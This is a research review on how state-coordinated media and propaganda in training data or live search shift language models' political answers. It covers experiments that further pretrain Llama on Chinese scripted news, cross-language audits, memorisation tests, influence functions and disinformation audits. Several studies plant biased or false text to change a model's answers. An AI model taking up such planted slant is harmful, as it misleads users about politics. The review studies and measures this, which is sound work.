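A model's ability to finish a party slogan is weak evidence of influence on its answers, because any site that quotes the slogan, even a critical one, could have supplied it. The researchers also tested three-sentence passages picked at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of these too. This is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data, but it doesn't show that the articles changed what the models say about China.

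### Further training on scripted news

Study 3 tested the effect on answers with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose original training included very little Chinese. The researchers gave separate copies of the model further pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, without a script, matched to the first set by topic, year and length
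- ordinary web pages from CulturaX with little or no state-coordinated wording, matched by length

Each copy then went through the same post-training, almost all of it in English. The researchers asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a base model that had the same post-training but no extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o should rate the copy's answer as more favourable to China half the time.

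After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it did so almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news matters most, because it separates the effect of government scripts from that of Chinese news in general. The gap probably understates the effect of state control as a whole, because the state also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles.

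Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the 6,400 examples contained no more than 3.3 million tokens. That maximum falls within the 1 to 5 million tokens at which Slocum and colleagues' Llama model began to affirm a planted falsehood. The outcomes aren't equivalent, though, because a model can become more favourable to a government without affirming any particular claim.

A rate of 80% shows how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so slight changes in wording count as much as reversals. Some of the changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the model trained on 64,000 examples of web pages both answered that it is. The model trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

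The published answers to another question show why favourability is a poor guide to truth. Asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on scripted news answered yes and praised the government for an open and transparent process. The model trained on ordinary web pages gave an equally favourable answer and added that China has a multi-party electoral system, which is false in any ordinary sense because the Communist Party allows no competitors for power. The model trained on unscripted news also called the elections fair, but mentioned that candidates need government approval. These are single answers, so they can't show which training text produced more falsehoods overall.

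The scripted news had its largest effect on answers in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. It also affected answers in other languages and scripts, especially Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English shifted less. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

Commercial training differs from this experiment in ways that probably weaken the effect. The Llama models were trained on the Chinese text at the end of pretraining, when new text has the most influence, and it wasn't mixed with other material. Waight and colleagues therefore present Study 3 as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, and write that they don't know how closely it matches commercial training.

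### The same question in Chinese and English

A model's answers tend to draw most on training text in the language of the question. If state media have influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In Study 4, the researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language, and nine annotators who didn't know the language of the original prompts chose the more favourable answer in each pair. The annotators chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time.

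For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, but the annotators clearly leaned towards the Chinese-prompted answer on some questions and the English-prompted one on others. A larger audit, with 828 questions about six countries, helps explain this variation. Its language-model judges showed no clear preference between the two answers on questions about Britain and the United States. On Russia and North Korea, they rated the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 53.5% to 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. The human annotators' questions also covered Russia, North Korea and their leaders.

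On China itself, all four models in the larger audit gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model from each company had the larger gap. This is only weak evidence that the gap grows with size, because there are just two pairs of models, and the models also differ in training data and post-training.

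Researchers' questions, such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?", may be blunter than the ones people normally ask. Study 5 therefore used real questions that mention Xi or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations, and 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

Only an estimated 1.7% or so of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat begin with a prompt about Chinese politics, based on the researchers' hand-checked sample. Of the 98 such conversations in the sample, 46 were requests to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and 29 were requests for information or an opinion. Slanted wording could therefore reach people who never used the chatbot, in text that carries the user's name.

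### Thirty-seven other countries

Study 6 tested for the same pattern in 37 countries, such as Hungary, Vietnam and Iceland, that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. The researchers excluded languages like Spanish because many countries with different media systems share them. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about 134 questions on each country's politics, in the national language and in English, and had GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus pick the more favourable answer. They measured press freedom with the Reporters Without Borders index.

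In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than those in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the national-language answers were more critical. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the press freedom index's two worst categories, so the result for less free countries is based on a small group that includes India, Türkiye, Vietnam and Turkmenistan.

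Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language with little training text and few speakers abroad. The condition about consistency fits Krestnikov's experiments with false algebra, in which models resisted random errors better than a consistent false rule. All three conditions can also apply to institutions other than governments and to accurate information. In a smaller case study of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health communication influences models too.

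### Could something else explain the gap?

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without state influence. If so, a model trained on their text would give more favourable answers in Chinese. Study 3 supports part of this explanation, since even web pages with little or no state-coordinated wording made Llama more favourable to China. But it also shows that scripted news has an additional effect. The commercial audits can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

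Study 6 faces a similar objection, because countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways. Their languages may have less text online, or more deferential ways of writing about leaders. To test for general politeness, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. Those answers generally didn't follow the pattern, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat kinder to China. The main result also held with five other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese.

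These checks make it unlikely that a quirk of language explains the pro-government answers, but they don't show that state media is the cause. Where criticizing the government is dangerous, private citizens and independent newspapers may also avoid it. A model trained only on their text would seem just as pro-government.

Post-training is harder to rule out. A company might train its assistant to be more cautious about politics in some languages, or do most of its post-training in English and leave the other languages closer to the pretrained model. Either could produce a gap in Studies 4 to 6, which tested finished assistants. Post-training can't explain the differences between the three sets of text in Study 3, because every model there had the same post-training. But the effect of the scripted news shrank when the researchers translated those post-training examples into Chinese. They used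 only 6,706 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would, so the experiment may overstate how much of the effect survives in a commercial assistant.

A government can also influence a model through the company that makes it. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found R1's answers more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from DeepSeek's training data, its post-training, or the rules that Chinese companies must follow.

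Those rules don't make all Chinese models alike. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI with hundreds of sensitive questions about China. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China lean includes agreement with official positions, so an answer that repeats a true official statement can count as pro-China.

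Most of the comparisons used a language model to judge which answer was more favourable, which is another possible source of error. The model could be biased towards untranslated text. To reduce this risk, the researchers showed it each pair twice, once with both answers in English and once with both in the other language, so each answer was translated in one of the two showings. They also had three people label a sample of the pairs from Study 4 and used those labels to correct the model's errors, which barely changed the results. In Study 6, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave similar verdicts on the Claude models' answers. These checks, together with the judgments of the nine human annotators in Study 4, make it unlikely that the judges created the gap.

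### The replication on newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated Studies 2, 4 and 6 on newer ones after Nature accepted the paper. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across the 37 countries and China, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* shows the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone.

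The replication's results aren't exactly comparable with the original study's. According to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the companion website, the replication leaves out every question a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study included refusals. This makes little difference for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. If DeepSeek refused the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers aren't typical of how it handles politics.

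The newer models also completed many more of the state media phrases. *Memorization Evidence* lists ten of these models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers gave them different instructions, because some would otherwise have commented on the phrase in English instead of finishing it, and also allowed longer replies. These changes could explain part of the increase. It is safer to compare state phrases with ordinary web phrases within each model, and the models still completed the state phrases at least as often.

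DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most pro-China answers of nine newer models in both English and Chinese. In spot checks, it used party expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy" in English. Asking this model questions in English would therefore do little to avoid the slant of Chinese-language text.

### Two scripts for one language

Comparing Chinese with English mixes the effect of state control with every other difference between the languages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoids some of this problem by comparing simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses, with traditional ones, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use. The same question can be written in both scripts with identical words and grammar, but computers encode the characters differently, so a model can associate each script with different training text.

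The researchers studied what they call censorship bias, the effect of training a model on text that remains after deletions, alterations and self-censorship. They first searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325. They don't report how much of the sites' text is there.

Researchers gave popular models open-ended requests in both simplified and traditional Chinese characters. When asked in simplified characters to describe the Uyghurs, ChatGPT wrote about their language, farming, music and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in traditional characters, it wrote that the Chinese government subjects Uyghurs to surveillance, mass detention and genocide.

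The first answer misleads mainly by leaving out the mass detention. A fact-checker checking each sentence could miss that omission. The second answer is more informative, but it presents genocide as settled fact, although governments and lawyers disagree about whether the term legally applies. A test that counted only false statements might rate the first answer higher.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the difference by training a classifier that told text from censored sources apart from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy. They found evidence of censorship bias in every model they tested. Answers to prompts in traditional characters were also more opinionated. They also asked questions in English and requested replies in each script, to test whether the language of the question or of the answer mattered.

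The design removes differences in grammar and translation, but not differences between the people who use each script. Writers in Taiwan have their own views of Beijing, so text in traditional characters isn't a neutral standard. An answer can also resemble text from censored sites and still be true. But the gap between answers in the two scripts may understate the influence of mainland text, because in Study 3 the scripted news also affected answers in traditional characters.

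Ahmed and colleagues also describe a study that comes closer to measuring truthfulness, in which Urman and Makhortykh compared chatbots' answers to questions about Russian politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Google's chatbot followed known Russian information controls most closely when asked in Russian, and it tended to give false information about Vladimir Putin's opponents. But the researchers tested a finished product with its own safeguards, so the results can't show that Russian state media in the training data caused the false answers.

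### Partisan news

The evidence on partisan outlets is thinner. In the clearest experiment, Feng and colleagues (2023) further pretrained older language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the models reflected the political bias of their training text, and this bias affected tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. Models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting misinformation from right-leaning sources than from left-leaning ones, and the reverse was true of models trained on right-leaning text.

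This is a more direct measure of truthfulness than a favourability score, because the models had to judge whether claims were false. But a model that fails to detect a false claim won't necessarily make that claim in its own answers. The more direct risk is in moderation and data filtering. If a developer used such a model to remove misinformation from training data, more of one side's falsehoods would remain for the next model to learn.

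A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues (2024), concerns post-training. They report that even a small amount of ideologically biased instruction data shifted a model's positions, including on topics the data didn't cover. This makes it harder to attribute a chatbot's slant to partisan websites, since a few biased examples in post-training could have a similar effect.

Ceron and colleagues counted left- and right-leaning documents in open corpora and found that the political leaning of the training data correlated strongly with the positions that models take on policy issues. They didn't retrain a model with a different balance of documents, so the correlation can't show that the documents caused the positions. It also concerns political stance rather than accuracy, since an accurate document can argue for either higher or lower taxes.

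Waight and colleagues studied the same kind of Chinese state media text in an open corpus and in a controlled training experiment, and linked it to differences in commercial models' answers. The research on partisan news comes from separate studies with different models and definitions of bias. It gives good reason to expect partisan training text to influence a model's political positions, but little basis for estimating how much a site such as Breitbart changes a commercial chatbot's answers, or how many of those answers become false.

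## Tracing a model's text back to its training sources

Suppose a chatbot with web search switched off gives a false answer about the laboratories in Ukraine. To find out which training documents led to the answer, researchers can test whether the model reproduces a suspected article, search the training corpus for the answer's wording, or estimate mathematically how much each document affected the answer. Retraining the model without a document would measure that document's effect directly, but doing this for billions of documents would take too much computing power.

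### Completion tests

In a completion test, a researcher gives a model the opening of a text and compares the model's continuation with the original. DFRLab ran these tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and no post-training.

| Text | Presence in Common Crawl | Llama's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 on alleged American biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
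| Press release for a documentary by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster | Captured | Almost word for word |
| Contact details of public relations firms linked to Glassbridge | Captured | Correct phone numbers and addresses |
| Articles from Reliable Recent News | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No match |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages captured, but no article text in those checked | No match |

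Reliable Recent News (RRN), which DFRLab calls Reliable Russian News, belongs to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation.

A model given an article's first sentence is very unlikely to reproduce most of the article by chance, so Llama had almost certainly trained on the RT text or something very close to it. The test can't show which website the text came from, because a copy on another site would have the same effect.

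A successful completion also does not prove that the exact passage was in the corpus. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. In some cases near-duplicates had stayed in the corpus, and in others the text was easy to predict, such as a counting sequence. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the passages the model could recite were software licences and other boilerplate. Near-duplicates hardly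 matter for research on propaganda, since a lightly edited RT article carries the same claims, but predictable text is a bigger problem, especially in short tests.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model reproduces text it wasn't trained on because the text is predictable. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens. It did so for 7.5% of the passages in its training data and for about 1.8% of comparable passages that couldn't have been in it, so predictability accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. The Chinese party phrases that Waight and colleagues tested had endings of only ten words, so some of those matches may also be due to predictability.

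Cooper and colleagues recommend always making this comparison. The researcher scores each text by the probability the model gives to its real ending, and then calculates:

p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unseen texts)

Suppose someone compared the biolabs article with 99 similar RT articles published after Llama's cutoff, and none scored as high. Then p would be 1/100, meaning that predictability alone would give such a result at most 1% of the time. The later articles would have to be newly written, because RT might reuse paragraphs that Llama had already seen. DFRLab doesn't report such a comparison, but its failed tests on Glassbridge articles show that Llama doesn't complete every article it is given.

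### What the failed test on RRN means

DFRLab concludes from the RRN result that a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model trains on it. That is true, since Meta filters its data, but the test can't show that Meta's filters removed RRN, because models recite only a fraction of their training text. According to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), that fraction grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text and the length of the prompt, and each tenfold increase in one of these adds a roughly constant amount. Common Crawl captured the one RT article at least 17 times. The 10,000 RRN pages could be thousands of different articles captured once or twice each. If so, Llama would probably recite little of them even if it had trained on them all.

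A model can also store traces of a text that never appear in its output. In tests on books with Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token ending could count as memorised at probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, because unseen text had even lower probabilities. In practice, sampling would never produce such an ending. Llama's weights are public, so a researcher could calculate the probabilities it gives to RRN articles and compare them with those for later articles. A negative result wouldn't prove that the RRN articles were absent from training.

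### Reciting a claim and asserting it

A model that can continue an RT article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about them. A direct question about the laboratories gives the model a different context, and the answer also depends on fact checks, ordinary reporting and post-training. DFRLab's completion tests therefore don't measure whether a model asserts RT's claim. Researchers would have to test that by asking the model directly, in many wordings and preferably after post-training.

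A model can also repeat a claim without copying its source's wording. For example, the model that Tian and Rizoiu trained on bushfire posts often repeated the false claim about arson arrests but changed the number of arrests, so a search for the posts' wording could have missed these answers.

### Searching the corpus

If a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an answer from an OLMo model with all of that model's training text, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can find a phrase in this index by halving the remaining range about 40 times.

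OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are long or contain rare words. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer, so it keeps 23 for a 458-token answer, the average length in the researchers' test. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch and ranks them by how closely their words match the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. Users can also see the original web address of most pretraining documents, which someone looking for text from RT or Breitbart would need.

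Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. A sentence about weapons laboratories could appear both in an RT article and in a fact check that quotes it, and the model might have produced the sentence without either. The system also shows at most ten matching documents, chosen at random, so it can omit a source. If 300 documents contain the phrase, a particular RT page has a 1 in 30 chance of being shown.

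Exact matching can fail when a model paraphrases its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each renamed variable broke a long match into shorter ones that appeared in many documents. Paraphrased news stories would probably cause the same problem, although the paper tested only code.

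In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a more flexible index of the training data for Apertus, an open Swiss model. It allows approximate matches and combined conditions, so a researcher could look for documents that mention Ukraine, laboratories and the Pentagon in any order. The index covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens, so a search with no results doesn't prove that a document is absent from the training data. The researchers tested it with searches for slurs, obscenities and chemical weapons, but not for false news.

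### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if developers removed one training document and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

- z is the training document, and q is the question with the answer under investigation.
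- L is the trained model's loss on a text.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list showing how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. The small ᵀ turns the list on its side so that it can be multiplied by the rest.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the slope of the average training loss changes as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to adjustments that would do little harm to the model's fit to the rest of the corpus.

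A positive influence means that removing the document should make the answer less likely. The estimated rise in loss is the influence divided by the number of training documents. In a toy model with one parameter and 1,000 training documents, if the two gradients are 2 and 3 and H is 4, the influence is 2 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1.5, and removing the document should raise the loss by 1.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0015. That would lower the probability of a one-token answer from 70% to about 69.9%.

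Unlike text search, influence functions can pick out a document that shares no phrase with the answer. But the formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small adjustment would lower the loss, which is rarely true of language models. The Hessian is also far too big to calculate, with 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so researchers use approximations.

Removing a single document is also poorly suited to measuring the influence of propaganda. If 2,000 articles repeat a false claim, the model would probably still learn it if any one of them were removed, so each article could get a low score even though together they caused the model to repeat the claim. Sindlinger and colleagues note that estimates for single documents tend to miss such group effects.

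Researchers tested three influence methods, which approximate the effect of training text on a model, by retraining small models. For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence that contained both names, as well as sentences with only one name if it was not too common. For facts that a model learned from the full corpus but not from the reduced one, they checked which sentences the methods ranked highest. At best, 35% of the top ten contained both names in one corpus, and 26% in Wikipedia. With one method, 66% of the top ten from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the names, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame", a serious risk for anyone who wants to name a news outlet as the source of a falsehood.

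Some of these sentences may have helped the model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) distinguishes documents that state a fact from documents that make the model more likely to state it, and finds that the two overlap more in larger models. But *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform relatively poorly across several tasks and suggests that their earlier successes came from particular case studies.

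### Political opinions and false claims

The closest test of influence methods on political content is *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), which added 50 biased answers about Joe Biden to the post-training data of Llama 3.1 8B and did the same for abortion. Negative responses rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. Influence scores can change when the same data arrives in a different order, so the paper's method compares the whole spread of scores during training with and without an example. It ranked more than 60% of the planted Biden answers in the top fifth, compared with 44% for an older method and 20% expected by chance. If the dataset had 1,000 clean examples, the top fifth would contain about 210 examples, of which only about 30 would be planted. That could narrow a manual search, but it is too inaccurate to establish that a particular document caused the bias. The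 planted answers were also opinions in a small post-training set, which are much easier to trace than false reports among billions of web pages.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, searched open corpora for opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases. They found documents by keyword and had a language model rate how far each one supported the court's decision. The views of two OLMo models correlated with those in their training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with those of surveyed Americans. GPT-4o's views also correlated significantly with those in Dolma, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data. The correlations may therefore reflect opinions common across the web, and they can't identify a model's sources.

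The same problem affects the average correlation of 0.88 that Ceron and colleagues found between models' political positions and their training data across eight policy issues. The pretraining corpora correlated with each other at 0.96, so a model's positions would probably correlate with another model's corpus almost as strongly as with its own.

No published study seems to have used search or influence functions to trace a false news claim from a model's answer back to particular training documents. Much of the data needed to do this now exists. Li and colleagues have labelled the state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and most of the indexed Apertus text comes from these two collections, so researchers could find out which of the articles Apertus was trained on. They would still need a set of fact-checked claims, with translations and paraphrases, and labels showing whether each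 matching document asserts, reports or rejects the claim.

Such a study would have to allow for gaps in Apertus's training data. The model's developers removed all text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages from earlier crawls. Reliable news sites had opted out far more often than unreliable ones, so much of the reporting that contradicts false claims may be missing from the corpus.

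Search could find training documents suspected of leading a model to make a claim, and influence functions could rank them. To establish cause, researchers would still have to train two versions of a smaller model, one without the documents that assert the claim and one without an equal number of similar documents that don't assert it, and ask both about the claim.

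## Chatbot audits: telling training data from live search

Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers usually can't trace a chatbot's answer to particular training documents. They can still audit the chatbot by asking it about known false claims and counting how often it repeats them or cites unreliable sites. But most chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so a false answer may come from a page the chatbot just fetched rather than from its training data.

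Training can't explain one recent case of chatbots repeating disinformation. On October 20, 2026, an X account posted a fake video accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Developers don't retrain commercial models overnight, so the claim must have come from live search or from the wording of the question. The article says the models "absorbed" the content, which readers could easily mistake for a reference to training.

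### Separating what a model learned from what it fetched

The most direct test is to ask the same questions with search on and off. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 8% of its answers without search and 5% with it. Search would then be correcting more falsehoods than it introduces. If the rates were 2% and 5%, the reverse would be true. A false answer without search doesn't show that the model learned the claim from a bad source, because it may have guessed.

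Dates can rule out training data as the source of a claim, since a model can't have learned it in training if it first appeared after the training data ends. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) uses chatbot answers from mid-July about false stories that appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots' information about the newest stories almost certainly came from search, but older claims could have come from training data or search.

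Testing a base model, as DFRLab did with Llama 3.1, rules out search and post-training as sources of its answers, but it doesn't show what the finished assistant tells users.

Researchers can also check whether the cited pages contain the claim. If an answer includes an odd detail that appears only on a cited page, the chatbot probably got it there. A claim missing from the cited pages may still have come from live search, because citations are incomplete. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked the right citation. In the Talarico case, AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports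 that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

Training affects a model's answers even when search is on, because it influences what the model searches for and how much weight it gives the pages it finds. For example, a model that learned in pretraining that a story is a hoax may dismiss a page that repeats it. Comparing answers with search on and off therefore measures the overall effect of searching, but it doesn't cleanly separate what training and search each contributed to an answer.

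### The main audits

NewsGuard started the public debate in March 2025 with an audit of ten chatbots, using 15 false stories spread by the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. Its researchers put each story to each chatbot in three styles, which they called innocent, leading and malign. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% debunked it, and 18.22% were non-responses, according to the text of the report in the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* quotes NewsGuard's explanation that the network works by "flooding search results and web crawlers". Flooded search results would affect live search and flooded crawlers would affect training, but we can't tell from the repetition rate which of them led a chatbot to repeat a story.

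Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots the following month. They asked 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them about NewsGuard's stories, and requested an explanation with links. They put every question to four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern.

Several other audits counted citations instead of false answers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), used questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, covered Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, covered the Latvian parliamentary election.

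Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe the largest audit in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, an article about their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their software generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news reports on Ukraine.

| Audit | Questions and answers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, 10 chatbots, 450 answers | Answer repeats the story | 33.55% |
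| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Answer confirms the claim; answer cites a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions in 5 languages, 4 chatbots, 300 answers | Answer cites a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
| FDD | About 180 questions, 3 chatbots | Answer cites a state-aligned outlet of any country | 57% |
| NPR | 30 questions on 15 false stories, 6 chatbots | Answer debunks the story | About 75% |
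| GDI | Questions on data voids, 2 models, 128 answers each on contested or false claims | Answer repeats the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 answers from 4 assistants | Answer cites a hostile-state source | Russian 34.6%, English 9.8%, Latvian 4.0% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Answer agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

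### Citing a source and repeating its claims

An answer can cite a propaganda site and still be accurate. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources in more than a third of the Russian-language answers, yet describe the answers as generally factual. Most of these citations were to overt Russian state media and institutions. The assistants rarely told users that the sources were state-affiliated, which is a fault even when the answer is accurate.

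Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, only four of which used the links to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the others warned that the claims were unverified or connected them to known disinformation. The remaining third treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site undue credibility.

Reports of these studies sometimes blur the distinction between citing a source and repeating its narratives. The Russia-focused website Riddle, for example, says ISD's 18% figure covers answers with "traces of pro-Kremlin narratives" or links to pro-Kremlin sources, but ISD counted only the sources.

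FDD's 57% also depends on its list of outlets. The list excludes the BBC, which FDD considers editorially independent, but includes Al Jazeera, which chatbots cited for 52% of the questions. Counting only Russian and Chinese outlets would give a much lower figure. FDD also found that answers could be more moderate than their sources. ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to articles whose headlines gave 70% and 81%. Part of that gap may be because the headlines counted no-go zones and areas under displacement orders.

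The audits also treat hedged answers differently. GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if it adds a warning. It asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and added that it had found no independent confirmation. That is a reasonable answer about an unverified report, but GDI counts it towards the 70%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented the claim as true in 28% and Mistral Large in 48%. Multiplying these shares by the repetition rates gives the share of all answers on contested claims that presented the claim as true, which is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Both are much closer to NewsGuard's figure than 70% is.

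NPR was stricter than Alyukov and colleagues about hedging. It asked whether an answer opened correctly, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the correct conclusion. A mixture of yes and no counted as "muddled", which NPR treated as a failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The source was a video impersonating the magazine. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Alyukov and colleagues recorded only whether an answer confirmed the false claim, so some answers that NPR would call muddled could pass their test.

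### Choice and wording of questions

GDI built its questions from subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Its 70% figure therefore describes the conditions in which chatbots are most likely to fail, not ordinary use. Greene and Shapiro also asked about Kremlin narratives but drew them from a much wider sample, and fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the narratives. The rate was even lower on ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

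The choice of stories doesn't fully explain why NewsGuard got 33% and Alyukov and colleagues got 5%. Alyukov's team asked its chatbots about five of NewsGuard's stories and got 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers in the study had come from those five stories, the rate would be 13%. The rest of the gap must come from the wording, the scoring, the particular stories and chatbots, or changes to the products.

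In ISD's results, the wording of a question clearly affected how often chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources. They did so 11% of the time for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The malicious questions left a chatbot little room to disagree. In one, the user claims to be a journalist and asks how Ukraine and NATO are dragging out the war for profit. ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok cited about the same number for each type.

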